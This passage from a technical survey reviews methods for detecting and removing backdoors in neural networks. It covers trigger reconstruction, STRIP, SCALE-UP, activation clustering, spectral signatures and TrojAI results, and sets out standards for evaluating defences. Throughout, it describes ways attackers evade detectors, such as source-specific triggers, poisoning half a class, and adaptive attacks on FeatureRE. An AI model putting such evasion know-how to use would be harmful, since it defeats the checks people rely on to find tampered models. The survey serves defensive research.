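| Trigger | K-Arm: backdoored models caught | FeatureRE: backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Colour filter | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
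| Warping (WaNet) | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Different pattern for each image | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

FeatureRE adds the assumption that the trigger's effect is separate from the model's ordinary features. An attack designed to mix the two cut FeatureRE's accuracy to 65%, but also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 7 points.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, kept the mask and pattern but let the search choose how to represent the image before applying them. A colour filter that alters every pixel may be a small change in some other representation. If φ converts an image to that representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back, the triggered image is

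x′ = φ⁻¹( (1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t )

When φ(x) = x, this is the Neural Cleanse formula. UNICORN trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹ while searching for m and t.

A search with this much freedom could easily find a trigger unrelated to the backdoor. UNICORN therefore adds a condition on activations, similar to FeatureRE's. The activations tied to the trigger must still produce the target class when the other activations come from a different image. Without this condition, the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers fell from 94% to 65% on one architecture.

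On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, triggers reconstructed by Neural Cleanse succeeded 92.4% of the time for a patch attack and 61.9% of the time for WaNet. Triggers reconstructed by UNICORN succeeded 99.6% and 99.95% of the time, respectively. These are not detection rates, which also depend on what the same search finds in clean models.

### Searching with queries alone

Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN all search by following gradients, which requires access to the weights. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case of a developer who has bought a model as a sealed program and can only run it. Its method tries out triggers and keeps those that work better.

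The attack success rate itself is a poor guide for such a search, because a slightly better trigger may not yet change any answers. DeBackdoor uses a smoothed version. For each of b clean images, let δ(x) be the target class's probability on the triggered image minus the highest probability of any other class. The search then maximises

(1/b) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x)))

where λ sets how sharply the score rises as the target class overtakes the others. This score increases as the target class catches up, even before it wins.

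DeBackdoor searches for a trigger by simulated annealing. It starts from a random trigger and repeatedly makes a small change, such as moving a patch or recolouring a pixel. It keeps every change that improves the trigger. It also keeps many that make the trigger worse early on, and fewer as the search continues, which helps it escape dead ends. The standard setting uses 32 images and 10,000 steps, which requires at least 320,000 queries for each class. That took about a minute on a graphics processor for the larger models, but it could be impractical on a web service that charges for queries or limits them.

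Popovic and colleagues report the following results on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | DeBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, works on all classes | 90% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Blended pattern, all classes | 70% / 0% | 90% / 4% |
| Colour filter, all classes | 13% / 5% | 100% / 0% |
| Patch, one source class | 7% / 5% | 88% / 4% |
| Blended pattern, one source class | 2% / 4% | 97% / 4% |
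| Colour filter, one source class | 2% / 5% | 100% / 0% |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing on source-specific triggers. DeBackdoor did worst on traffic signs, where it caught 74% of the models with source-specific filters. FreeEagle, which reads the model's internal activations, caught 84%. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for the older methods from the FreeEagle paper instead of rerunning those methods.

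DeBackdoor's advantage comes partly from the defender already knowing which types of trigger to look for. Its templates for candidate triggers covered every type in the table. For WaNet, where it separated clean and backdoored models perfectly, the template used the attack's warping formula and the grid sizes from the original paper. Popovic and colleagues compare the method to antivirus software, because it may miss a new attack until somebody adds a template for it. The defender also needs the model's output probabilities, since the smoothed score can't be calculated from the predicted label alone.

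Large triggers are a problem for these tests too. On handwritten digits, some patches measured 10 × 10 pixels in a 28 × 28 image, which is large enough to redraw the digit. Patches of that size also worked on clean models, and DeBackdoor's AUROC, here for ranking models instead of inputs, fell from 100% to 90%. DeBackdoor most often found patches that turned other digits into an 8, because that change is easy to make.

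### Learning from example models

A defender can train a classifier to recognise backdoored models without describing their triggers. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this with a system called MNTD. The defender trains many small models for the same task as the suspect, some clean and some with backdoors chosen at random from a wide range of triggers and target classes. MNTD puts the same ten inputs into each model and trains a classifier on the outputs, while gradient descent adjusts the inputs to bring out the differences between clean and backdoored models. The defender can then judge a suspect model with ten queries.

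MNTD does not rely on a small input change that leads to a single target class, so it can cover models with only two classes and "all-to-all" backdoors, in which the trigger turns each digit into the next one. Across image, speech, text and tabular tasks, it reached an average AUROC of 97%, using a clean data set 2% the size of the attacker's. A version that chose part of the detector at random at run time still reached about 90% against attackers who knew how it worked.

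MNTD relies on the defender's example backdoors resembling the attacker's. In Wang, Mei and colleagues' FeatureRE experiments on WaNet, MNTD caught 16 of 20 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4 of 20 clean ones, while FeatureRE caught 18 and flagged no clean models. Popovic and colleagues attribute MNTD's weaker results on a public set of 2,000 test models to the same mismatch. Unfamiliar architectures can also make detection less reliable, as they did for the detectors in *ArcGen*. MNTD also requires the defender to train a new collection of models for each task.

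### The TrojAI competitions

The largest comparison so far comes from TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA that ran competitions on models hidden from the contestants. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The main alternative was weight analysis, which checks the weights for statistical anomalies without running any inputs. Weight analysis was faster and worked best on small models when the defender had example models to compare, but was much less effective on large ones.

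In the image classification rounds from 2020 to 2022, the best AUROC among teams using trigger reconstruction ranged from 86% to 93%. Results varied widely between teams. In the February 2021 round, one team reached 93% and another 61% on the same models. In a 2024 round on classifiers of network traffic, the reported score was 71%.

The 2022 round on object detectors used one data set and two architectures, which favoured classifiers trained on example models. The 2023 round, also on object detectors, mixed data sets and architectures, and a trigger search called ODSCAN won with an AUROC of 93%, about 21% ahead of the next entry. Speed mattered too, because the 2022 round allowed ten minutes per model. ODSCAN needed a few hundred seconds, while older searches, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average because an object detector has many more combinations of object, position and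 class to search.

Some teams combined the approaches. TopoTrigger reconstructs several different candidate triggers for each model, favouring compact shapes, and passes their size, colour and shape to a classifier trained on example models. Its accuracy rose by about 10 points for every tenfold increase in example models.

Reese and colleagues also report that gradient-based searches tend to succeed because a backdoored model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs. A roughly correct trigger therefore already works a little, and the search can improve it. One TrojAI team built an attack, GRASP, that prevents roughly correct triggers from guiding the search in this way.

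False alarms remained a problem because clean models can have small natural triggers, such as a learned link between grass and cows. The Ex-Ray method tries to screen these out. It finds the neurons that distinguish two classes in clean images, and dismisses a reconstructed trigger that acts mainly through the same neurons. Adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%. Like FeatureRE, Ex-Ray assumes that a planted trigger uses different neurons from those that normally distinguish the classes.

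## Tests that look for odd inputs and odd activations

An attacker has to put the trigger in an input to use a backdoor, and one who poisoned the data has already left it in the training set. A defender may therefore not need to reconstruct the trigger. They can look for examples that the model processes differently, either by checking each input as it arrives, as NEO does, or by searching the training set.

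Tests on incoming inputs rely on a trigger determining the model's answer almost regardless of the rest of the input, while tests on training examples rely on triggered examples producing activations that can be separated from those of clean ones.

### STRIP: blending the input with other images

If someone lays a half-transparent photograph of a ship over one of a cat, a classifier will usually become less sure of its answer. If the cat picture contains a trigger that overrides everything else, the classifier should keep giving the target class with confidence. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this difference into a test:

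1. STRIP makes 100 copies of the incoming image and blends each with a random clean image.
2. The model gives its class probabilities for each blend.
3. STRIP calculates the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how unsure the model is.
4. It averages the 100 entropies and flags the image if the average is no higher than a threshold.

If yₙᵢ is the probability that blend n belongs to class i, and N is the number of blends, the average is

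H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

With ten classes, the entropy of a model's prediction ranges from 0 bits, when all the probability is on one class, to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, when it is spread evenly.

The formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is on each blend, not whether its predictions differ between blends. With complete confidence in every prediction, a model that predicted 5, 3, 0 and 7 on four blends would score 0 bits, the same as one that predicted 7 every time. STRIP works because predictions on blends of clean images are usually uncertain, though only slightly. Clean images averaged about 1 bit on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 bits on handwritten digits, out of a maximum of 3.32.

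To set the threshold, the defender runs STRIP on clean images, fits a normal distribution to their entropies and chooses a false alarm rate. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false alarm rate then puts the threshold near 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27 bits.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on five combinations of data set and trigger, with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it missed 1.85% of the digits with a small square trigger and none of the triggered images in the other four tests. On traffic signs, ten blends per image were enough, and checking an image took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

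A 1% false alarm rate can be a burden on a system in use. If one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, a detector that catches them all would still raise about 100 false alarms for each trigger.

STRIP also handled two cases that are difficult for Neural Cleanse. In one, the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, and STRIP separated triggered from clean images without error. In the other, the model had ten triggers, each leading to a different class. STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the images containing each trigger, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Trigger size and the number of target classes matter less for STRIP because it never compares classes with each other.

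Source-specific triggers are harder for STRIP to detect. Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that worked on seven classes and mostly failed on the others. Triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions, but a defender would need some triggered images to use the difference. Gao and colleagues concede that an attacker may evade STRIP with such a trigger.

### SCALE-UP: brightening the input

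STRIP needs the model's output probabilities, but many services return only a label. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs only labels. The test makes five versions of each image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11, capping the results at full brightness, and counts how many versions keep the original label. An image that keeps its label in four of the five versions scores 0.8. The test flags images that score above a threshold.

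Brightening is a drastic change. At a factor of 3, every pixel value above a third of the maximum becomes the maximum, so much of an ordinary photograph washes out. A white square stays white. The surprise is that SCALE-UP also works on triggers that are not bright patches, as these AUROC scores on CIFAR-10 show:

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP, no clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.9% | 97.1% |
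| Patch, correct labels | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| Patch whose position and appearance vary | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image, correct labels | 67.1% | 81.6% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 47.5% | 91.8% |
| Different pattern for each image | 49.8% | 94.5% |

STRIP did no better than guessing on the last two, probably because blending in a second photograph obscures a slight warp or a faint pattern, so the trigger no longer determines the model's prediction as it would on the original image.

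Images from some classes keep their predicted labels under brightening more often than images from others, which causes false alarms. If the defender has a few clean images from each class, SCALE-UP can adjust for this, but in these tests the adjustment raised the average AUROC only from 92.8% to 93.3%.

Guo and colleagues partly explain why the test works. They prove, for a simplified kind of model, that brightened triggered images keep the target label as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks use far fewer poisoned examples, but the test still worked at a poison rate of 0.4%, with an AUROC above 95% on the triggered images that fooled the model.

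Training a backdoor specifically to give correct answers on brightened triggered images lowered the AUROC to 46.7%, but it made the backdoor fragile, and a little random noise stopped many of the triggers from working.

### Lite-BD and TRIM: repairing the input

Tests that only flag suspicious inputs don't classify them. Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, try to remove the trigger and then classify the resulting image. They first compared ten ways of altering and restoring an image, such as blurring and then sharpening it, and found that shrinking and then enlarging it disrupted triggers the most.

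Lite-BD shrinks each image, then enlarges it with a neural network trained to restore detail in ordinary photographs. If this changes the model's label, Lite-BD treats the change as the result of destroying a trigger and keeps the restored image. If not, it removes one band of spatial frequencies at a time, from broad gradients to fine texture, and checks the label again after each removal. If the label never changes, Lite-BD treats the image as clean and returns the model's answer for the original.

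Each step deals with different triggers. On CIFAR-10, shrinking and enlarging alone cut the success rate of a patch attack to 4.0%, but an attack using faint stripes still succeeded 95.3% of the time. Frequency filtering alone cut the stripe attack's success rate to 3.2% but left the patch attack's at 98.2%. With both steps, the rates were 1.7% for the patch attack and 22.6% for the stripe attack. The stripe attack succeeded more often against both steps than against filtering alone, probably because the filter received an image that the first step had already altered.

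Lite-BD reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 7.2%, and took about 0.05 seconds per image. Clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 88.2%. The loss comes from clean images whose labels change when Lite-BD alters them, since it returns the others unchanged. Lite-BD worked less well on traffic signs, where the patch attack still succeeded 54.4% of the time.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) updates NEO's approach with a method called TRIM. An image segmentation model divides the picture into regions, and TRIM repaints one region at a time to match its surroundings. If the predicted label changes, TRIM treats that region as part of a trigger. Unlike NEO, TRIM needs no clean images, but it also lacks NEO's step of pasting a suspect patch onto other images to check whether their labels change. Instead, it skips large regions because they are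 probably the main object. It can miss a weak trigger when a stronger one in the same image determines the label.

### Activation clustering

An attacker might take a stop sign with a yellow square on it and label it as a speed-limit sign. A backdoored network puts it in the same class as real speed-limit signs, but does so because it has detected a stop sign and a yellow square. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that this difference in how the network reaches the same class should be visible in its last hidden layer.

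In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect data and records one layer's activations for every training example. For each class, the defender then reduces the activations to ten numbers per example and sorts the examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

On handwritten digits with 10% poisoned data, the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation came from the network's processing. Accuracy was 100% on traffic signs and on film reviews with a signature as the trigger.

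But k-means always produces two clusters, even if every example is clean. The defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned, and Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing so:

- **Size.** A small cluster is suspicious, since clean classes tend to split more evenly.
- **Separation.** A standard measure called the silhouette score shows how distinct the two clusters are.
- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the removed examples. Clean ones mostly get their original label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

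Retraining takes the most computation of the options and was the most reliable. Cluster size could not have told a poisoned class from a clean one, because clean handwritten fours split into two clusters of 30% and 70%, while a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29% to 71%. The silhouette score could not have revealed the poison in the warning signs either, since it was 0.09 with or without it. The model retrained without the removed examples gave 99% of the removed poisoned signs the label of the class they came from, and all of the removed clean ones their original label.

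### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each training example a score instead of sorting examples into clusters. Let aᵢ be the activations of example i in a late layer, ā the average over all examples with the same label, and v the direction in which those activations vary most. The score is the squared projection onto that direction:

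sᵢ = ( (aᵢ − ā) · v )²

A group of poisoned examples far from the rest of the class increases the class's variance in the direction of the group. The direction v then points roughly towards the group, so the poisoned examples score highly.

Take a case with a single activation, so there is only one direction. A class has 95 clean points centred on 0 and 5 poisoned points centred on 6, and each group has a variance of 1. The mean of all 100 points is 0.3. A group's average score is its variance plus the squared distance from its centre to that mean:

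clean: 1 + 0.3² ≈ 1.1

poisoned: 1 + 5.7² ≈ 33.5

If the poisoned points are centred on 1 instead, the overall mean is 0.05 and the averages are

clean: 1 + 0.05² ≈ 1.0

poisoned: 1 + 0.95² ≈ 1.9

Scores within each group vary by much more than 0.9, so the groups overlap. The method removes 1.5 times as many examples as the defender thinks an attacker could have poisoned, or seven to eight here. If the points are normally distributed, those removed would almost always include all five poisoned points with a shift of 6, but about one with a shift of 1.

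A real layer has many activations, which makes small shifts even harder to find. A shift of 6 raises the variance in its own direction from 1 to about 2.7, while a shift of 1 raises it only to about 1.05. Ordinary differences between clean images could easily produce more variance than that in another direction, and v would then point in that direction instead.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if their centres are at least √(6/ε) standard deviations apart, where ε is the poisoned share of the class. For 5% poison, that is about 11. The guarantee is conservative because it covers distributions of almost any shape. For normally distributed points, 6 standard deviations is plenty.

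They tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. It removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 main runs. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a clean network. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%.

Spectral signatures removes the highest-scoring examples from every class, including classes with no poison, so it does not show whether there is a backdoor. It also needs a limit on the amount of poison to expect, and several attacks at once can make that limit wrong. When Alex and colleagues put seven backdoors into one CIFAR-10 training set, spectral signatures did best overall among the existing defences they tested, but three of the backdoors still worked almost every time.

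### When poison fills half the class

Both methods depend on the poisoned examples being a minority of their class, which is a stricter condition than a low poison rate. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) distinguishes the poisoned share of a class from the poison rate, and *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) shows why the distinction matters. Tamang tested both methods on CIFAR-10 with a small bright square as the trigger, training five models at each poison rate, and counted a cluster as poisoned if it held at most 35% of its class.

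| Poison rate | Poisoned share of target class | Attack success rate | Clustering: poisoned images caught | Spectral signatures: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 54.5% |

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. At a poison rate of 10%, the attacker gives another 5,000 images the target label, so half the images with that label are poisoned. Neither half is small enough to trigger the 35% rule, and clustering flagged nothing in any of the five models.

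The spectral score fails when the groups are equal in size because the mean then lies halfway between them. Both groups get the same average score, however clearly they are separated. In the one-dimensional case with a shift of 6, that score is 1 + 3² = 10. Adding poison can therefore hide a backdoor from these tests, but it also makes the poisoning easier for a person to notice, because half the images in the target class would show something else.

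Tamang also ran both methods on clean data. Clustering raised no false alarms in three of the five CIFAR-10 runs but flagged about 3% of the images in each of the other two.

### What the defender needs

| Test | What it checks | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | each input in use | queries that return probabilities | some clean images |
| SCALE-UP | each input in use | queries that return labels | none, or a few clean images per class |
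| Lite-BD | each input in use | queries that return labels | none |
| Activation clustering | training examples | activations of the last hidden layer | the whole training set |
| Spectral signatures | training examples | activations of a late layer | the whole training set and a limit on the amount of poison |

The three input tests need only query access to the model and do not depend on how the backdoor was inserted. Activation clustering and spectral signatures work with many architectures, but only against data poisoning, because the other kinds of attack leave no poisoned examples in the stored training set.

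### Physical objects as triggers

Most early tests used triggers digitally pasted into the image. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used real objects instead. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, some of them wearing sunglasses, a bandana, earrings, coloured stickers, white tape or one of two temporary tattoos. With a poison rate of 25%, six of the seven triggers fooled one face recognition model at least 98% of the time, and its clean accuracy was 98% or higher. Earrings worked only 69% of the time, because the model made little use of anything beyond the face.

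All the defences they tried did badly against the six successful triggers:

- Activation clustering missed 35% to 76% of the poisoned photographs and wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones.
- Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned photographs, depending on the object. Removing what it found and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than 2%.
- STRIP caught between 11% and 41% of the triggered inputs at a false alarm rate of 5%.
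- Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in 60% of the models with sticker triggers, but in none of those with bandanas or tattoos.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the first result to the network's familiarity with such objects. Clean and triggered photographs activated many of the same neurons, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86. STRIP failed because a real object is hard to see under another photograph, so the model's predictions varied as they would for a clean image.

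The poison rate may account for part of the failure. If a quarter of the training photographs are poisoned and the clean ones are spread evenly over ten people, about 77% of the photographs labelled as the target person are poisoned. Activation clustering and spectral signatures would work poorly with a majority that large, whatever the trigger, so their results are weaker evidence about physical objects than they seem. STRIP does not use the training set, so its low detection rates are stronger evidence that an ordinary object can control a model's output without dominating a blended image.

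## What counts as passing a defence

Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in any of the face recognition models with bandana or tattoo triggers, but a test that never flags anything would have given the same result. Before we count a model as passing, we need to know how often the test flags clean models and how much clean accuracy the attacker gave up.

### Distinguishing advantage

Suppose a defender runs a test on 100 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. It flags 30 of the backdoored models, a detection rate of 30%, and 18 of the clean ones, a false alarm rate of 18%. The distinguishing advantage is the difference between the two rates:

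distinguishing advantage = 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12

A perfect test has an advantage of 1. A test that flags backdoored and clean models equally often has an advantage of 0, even when it flags every model and so has a detection rate of 100%. On the error scale that Pichler and colleagues use, the test in this example scores 0.44 and guessing scores 0.5.

With only 200 models, an advantage of 0.12 might be luck. Its standard error is

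√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.06,

so the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.24. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many models, which is expensive. Reese and colleagues report that each of the simpler TrojAI models took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 800 models would take 4,000 to 8,000 hours.

The advantage also depends on the threshold. Most tests give each model a score, and a stricter threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. AUROC avoids the choice of threshold by summarising performance across all of them. TrojAI originally scored contestants by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The organisers switched to AUROC after teams had spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalty. A high AUROC means that the test ranks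 models well, but a defender with one suspect model still has to pick a threshold.

### Clean control models

Calculating a defence's false alarm rate requires testing it on clean models. Pichler and colleagues observed in 2024 that almost all work on defences used only backdoored models and reported no false alarm rate.

The clean models also have to vary as real ones do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a language model's weights. Its threshold was the highest score in a reserved set of clean models, and at first it raised no false alarms. But two clean models later trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. With the weight changes rescaled, the detector flagged none of six clean models instead of two, and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

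TrojAI's detectors had a similar weakness. Reese and colleagues found that many of them were robust to changes in architecture and source data but extremely sensitive to settings such as learning rate and length of training. When the organisers ran detectors from one image classification round on models from other rounds, several did much worse. One team's detector did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after.

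*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) has a better set of controls. For each combination of data set and architecture, the researchers trained 18 clean models with random learning rates, batch sizes and seeds, to match the 18 backdoored models they kept for each type of attack. With so few models, a test that flags none of the 18 clean ones could still have a false alarm rate as high as 15%, at the 95% confidence level.

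False alarm rates can be high even for a cautious method. The defence in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which checks a model for a backdoor and repairs the model if it finds one, flagged 12 of 48 clean models (25%). If it also flagged 25% of models with some new backdoor, that backdoor would have passed, because the defence would have flagged those models no more often than clean ones.

### Limits on accuracy and attack success

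An attacker can often make a backdoor harder to detect by accepting a less accurate model. The attack on FeatureRE reduced that test's accuracy to 65%, but it also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 7 points. This attack would be a serious threat if the allowed loss of clean accuracy were 10 points, but it would not count as a success if the limit were 5. The researcher therefore has to state the limit before running the test.

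Some studies instead set a fixed minimum for clean accuracy. The object detection study kept a backdoored model only if its mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1, was above 0.6 on clean images. TrojAI's 2023 question-answering round required an F1 score, another accuracy measure from 0 to 1, above 0.75. A fixed minimum excludes broken models but does not limit how much the backdoor reduces accuracy. A detector that would have scored 0.8 without the backdoor could fall to 0.61 and still qualify. Comparing the backdoored model with clean ones trained in the same way is more informative.

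A poisoned model passes a defence only if its backdoor also works. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on several image data sets. One was BppAttack, whose trigger slightly reduces the number of colours in an image. On one data set with a poison rate of 5%, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, and a measure of the distance between clean and triggered activations was 1.36. At a poison rate of 0.3%, the success rate fell to 5%, so the network had hardly learned the backdoor. The distance fell to 0.05, which on its own would look like excellent stealth.

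### Four levels of passing

With those conditions in place, "the model passes" can still mean four things, from weakest to strongest:

1. It passes one named test at one threshold.
2. It passes a set of tests.
3. It passes tests whose designers know the attack.
4. It passes every efficient test.

It is easy to show that a poisoned model passes one test, and easy to read too much into that result. A slightly different threshold can make the same model fail, and another test may check for a sign that the attacker did nothing to hide.

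A set of tests is harder to pass than a single test, but it also raises more false alarms, so the relevant advantage is that of the whole set. If a defender runs five independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, and rejects any model that fails at least one, they will reject 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of clean models.

The tests also need to cover different signs of a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues measured how much each attack changed the image, how clearly it separated triggered from clean activations, and how far it concentrated the backdoor in a few parts of the network. BppAttack changed the image least, Adap-Patch separated the activations least, and Grond left the smallest trace in the weights. Five tests that all examine the image could therefore miss a backdoor that one test of the activations would catch. Tajalli and colleagues warn that evading a defence does not show that an attack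 leaves no trace, because defences are incomplete and keep changing.

Defence designers who know the attack can use it to build their own backdoored models and look for what those models have in common. They must not know the trigger, because testing a model with its trigger would expose any working backdoor. Passing a defence designed this way is much stronger evidence of stealth than passing only older defences.

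This differs from an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence. Pichler and colleagues argue that a fair evaluation of a defence lets the attacker respond to it once it is published. An evaluation of a claim that a backdoor is hard to detect should instead let the defender respond to the published attack.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. No experiment can cover every efficient test, including those not yet invented, so this last claim needs a mathematical proof.

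### Surviving removal

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, for example by retraining every model they receive. A backdoor that passes every detection test might disappear after a little retraining, while one that is easy to detect might survive it. Results for detection and removal therefore have to be separate.

TrojAI scored removal with a measure called Fidelity. Let A be the attack success rate and C the clean accuracy:

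Fidelity = (A before − A after) ÷ A before × (C after ÷ C before)

Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 94% to 90%. Its Fidelity is 0.95 × 0.957 ≈ 0.91. If clean accuracy falls to 47% instead, the score is 0.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.48. A defence that preserves clean accuracy but cuts the attack success rate only to 52% also scores 0.48. In the second case the model is too inaccurate to use, and in the third the backdoor still works about half the time, so the two parts of the score are worth reporting separately.

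It also matters to test removal methods on clean models, because a repair can lower their accuracy. In *LoRA as Oracle*, two removal methods, NAD and I-BAU, lowered the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average and left one model below 10%. The paper's own method rejects any repair that lowers accuracy by more than 5 points. In its 12 false alarms, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average and by 4.7 at most.

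### What 183 defence papers tested

Few published evaluations meet these standards. Of the 183 papers Abad and colleagues collected from leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, about 58% considered an adaptive attacker. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These figures may overstate how rigorous the evaluations were, because they include papers that tried only weak adaptive attacks.

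Only 9 of the 183 papers reported how stealthy the attacks were. More than 73% used MNIST's handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the 1,000-class ImageNet-1K. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021.

Many papers also left out the defence's drawbacks. At security conferences, about 80% reported the attack success rate but only 39% reported clean accuracy. At AI conferences, the figures were 65% and 48%. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

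### The experiments of Abad and colleagues

Abad and colleagues then tested 16 of the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments. The data sets were MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which consists of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

The five attacks were the *BadNets* patch, a blended pattern, WaNet's warping, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, and Narcissus leaves every label correct. Poison rates ranged from 0.5% to 20%, and some runs had no poison. Every defence used the default settings from its published code. The runs that finished took more than 170 days of computing time, not counting those for Neural Cleanse and UNICORN.

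The table shows averages for nine of the defences on CIFAR-100. With no attack or defence, the four networks averaged about 80% clean accuracy. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded about 74% of the time, averaged over all poison rates.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success rate, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 55.2% | 18.1% |
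| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 63.2% | 62.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| BaDExpert | 82.4% | 82.1% | 73.9% |

AIBD has by far the lowest attack success rate in the table, but it leaves a model that gets 97% of clean images wrong. This happens even without an attack, so the defence causes the damage rather than the poison. AIBD's Fidelity would be about 0.04.

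BaDExpert has the opposite problem. It preserved clean accuracy, but the attacks succeeded about as often as they did without a defence. Xie and colleagues had measured an AUROC of 99% for BaDExpert on CIFAR-10, so good results on one data set may not carry over to another with the same settings. (BaDExpert's clean accuracy is above the undefended average probably because some of its runs failed and the average leaves them out.)

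On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB offered the best compromise, cutting the success rate of simple, localised triggers to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. The Narcissus attack was harder to stop. AIBD and Metasift suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace lowered its success rate to about 22%, with a clean accuracy of 53%.

A defence that handles difficult attacks may still fail against simple ones. Incompatibility clustering, which looks for poisoned examples before training, left the *BadNets* patch with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97% to 99% without any defence.

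A defence that runs on any architecture may not work equally well on all of them, and many defences did worse on the vision transformer than on the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace cut the average attack success rate to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to 51% on the transformer. On MNIST, several defences that hardly affected the convolutional networks badly damaged the transformer's clean accuracy.

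Metasift, which picks out a clean subset of the training data, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, the largest data set. Clean accuracy stayed at about 71%, roughly the same as without a defence, and the average attack success rate was at most 1.4% at every poison rate. Metasift also worked well on the vision transformer.

The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model, or did not finish within the time limit. NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes, yet the average attack success rate after NAD was still about 50%. If a network predicts the same class for every image, its attack success rate is 100% when that class is the target and 0% otherwise, so the 50% average probably reflects broken networks rather than working backdoors.

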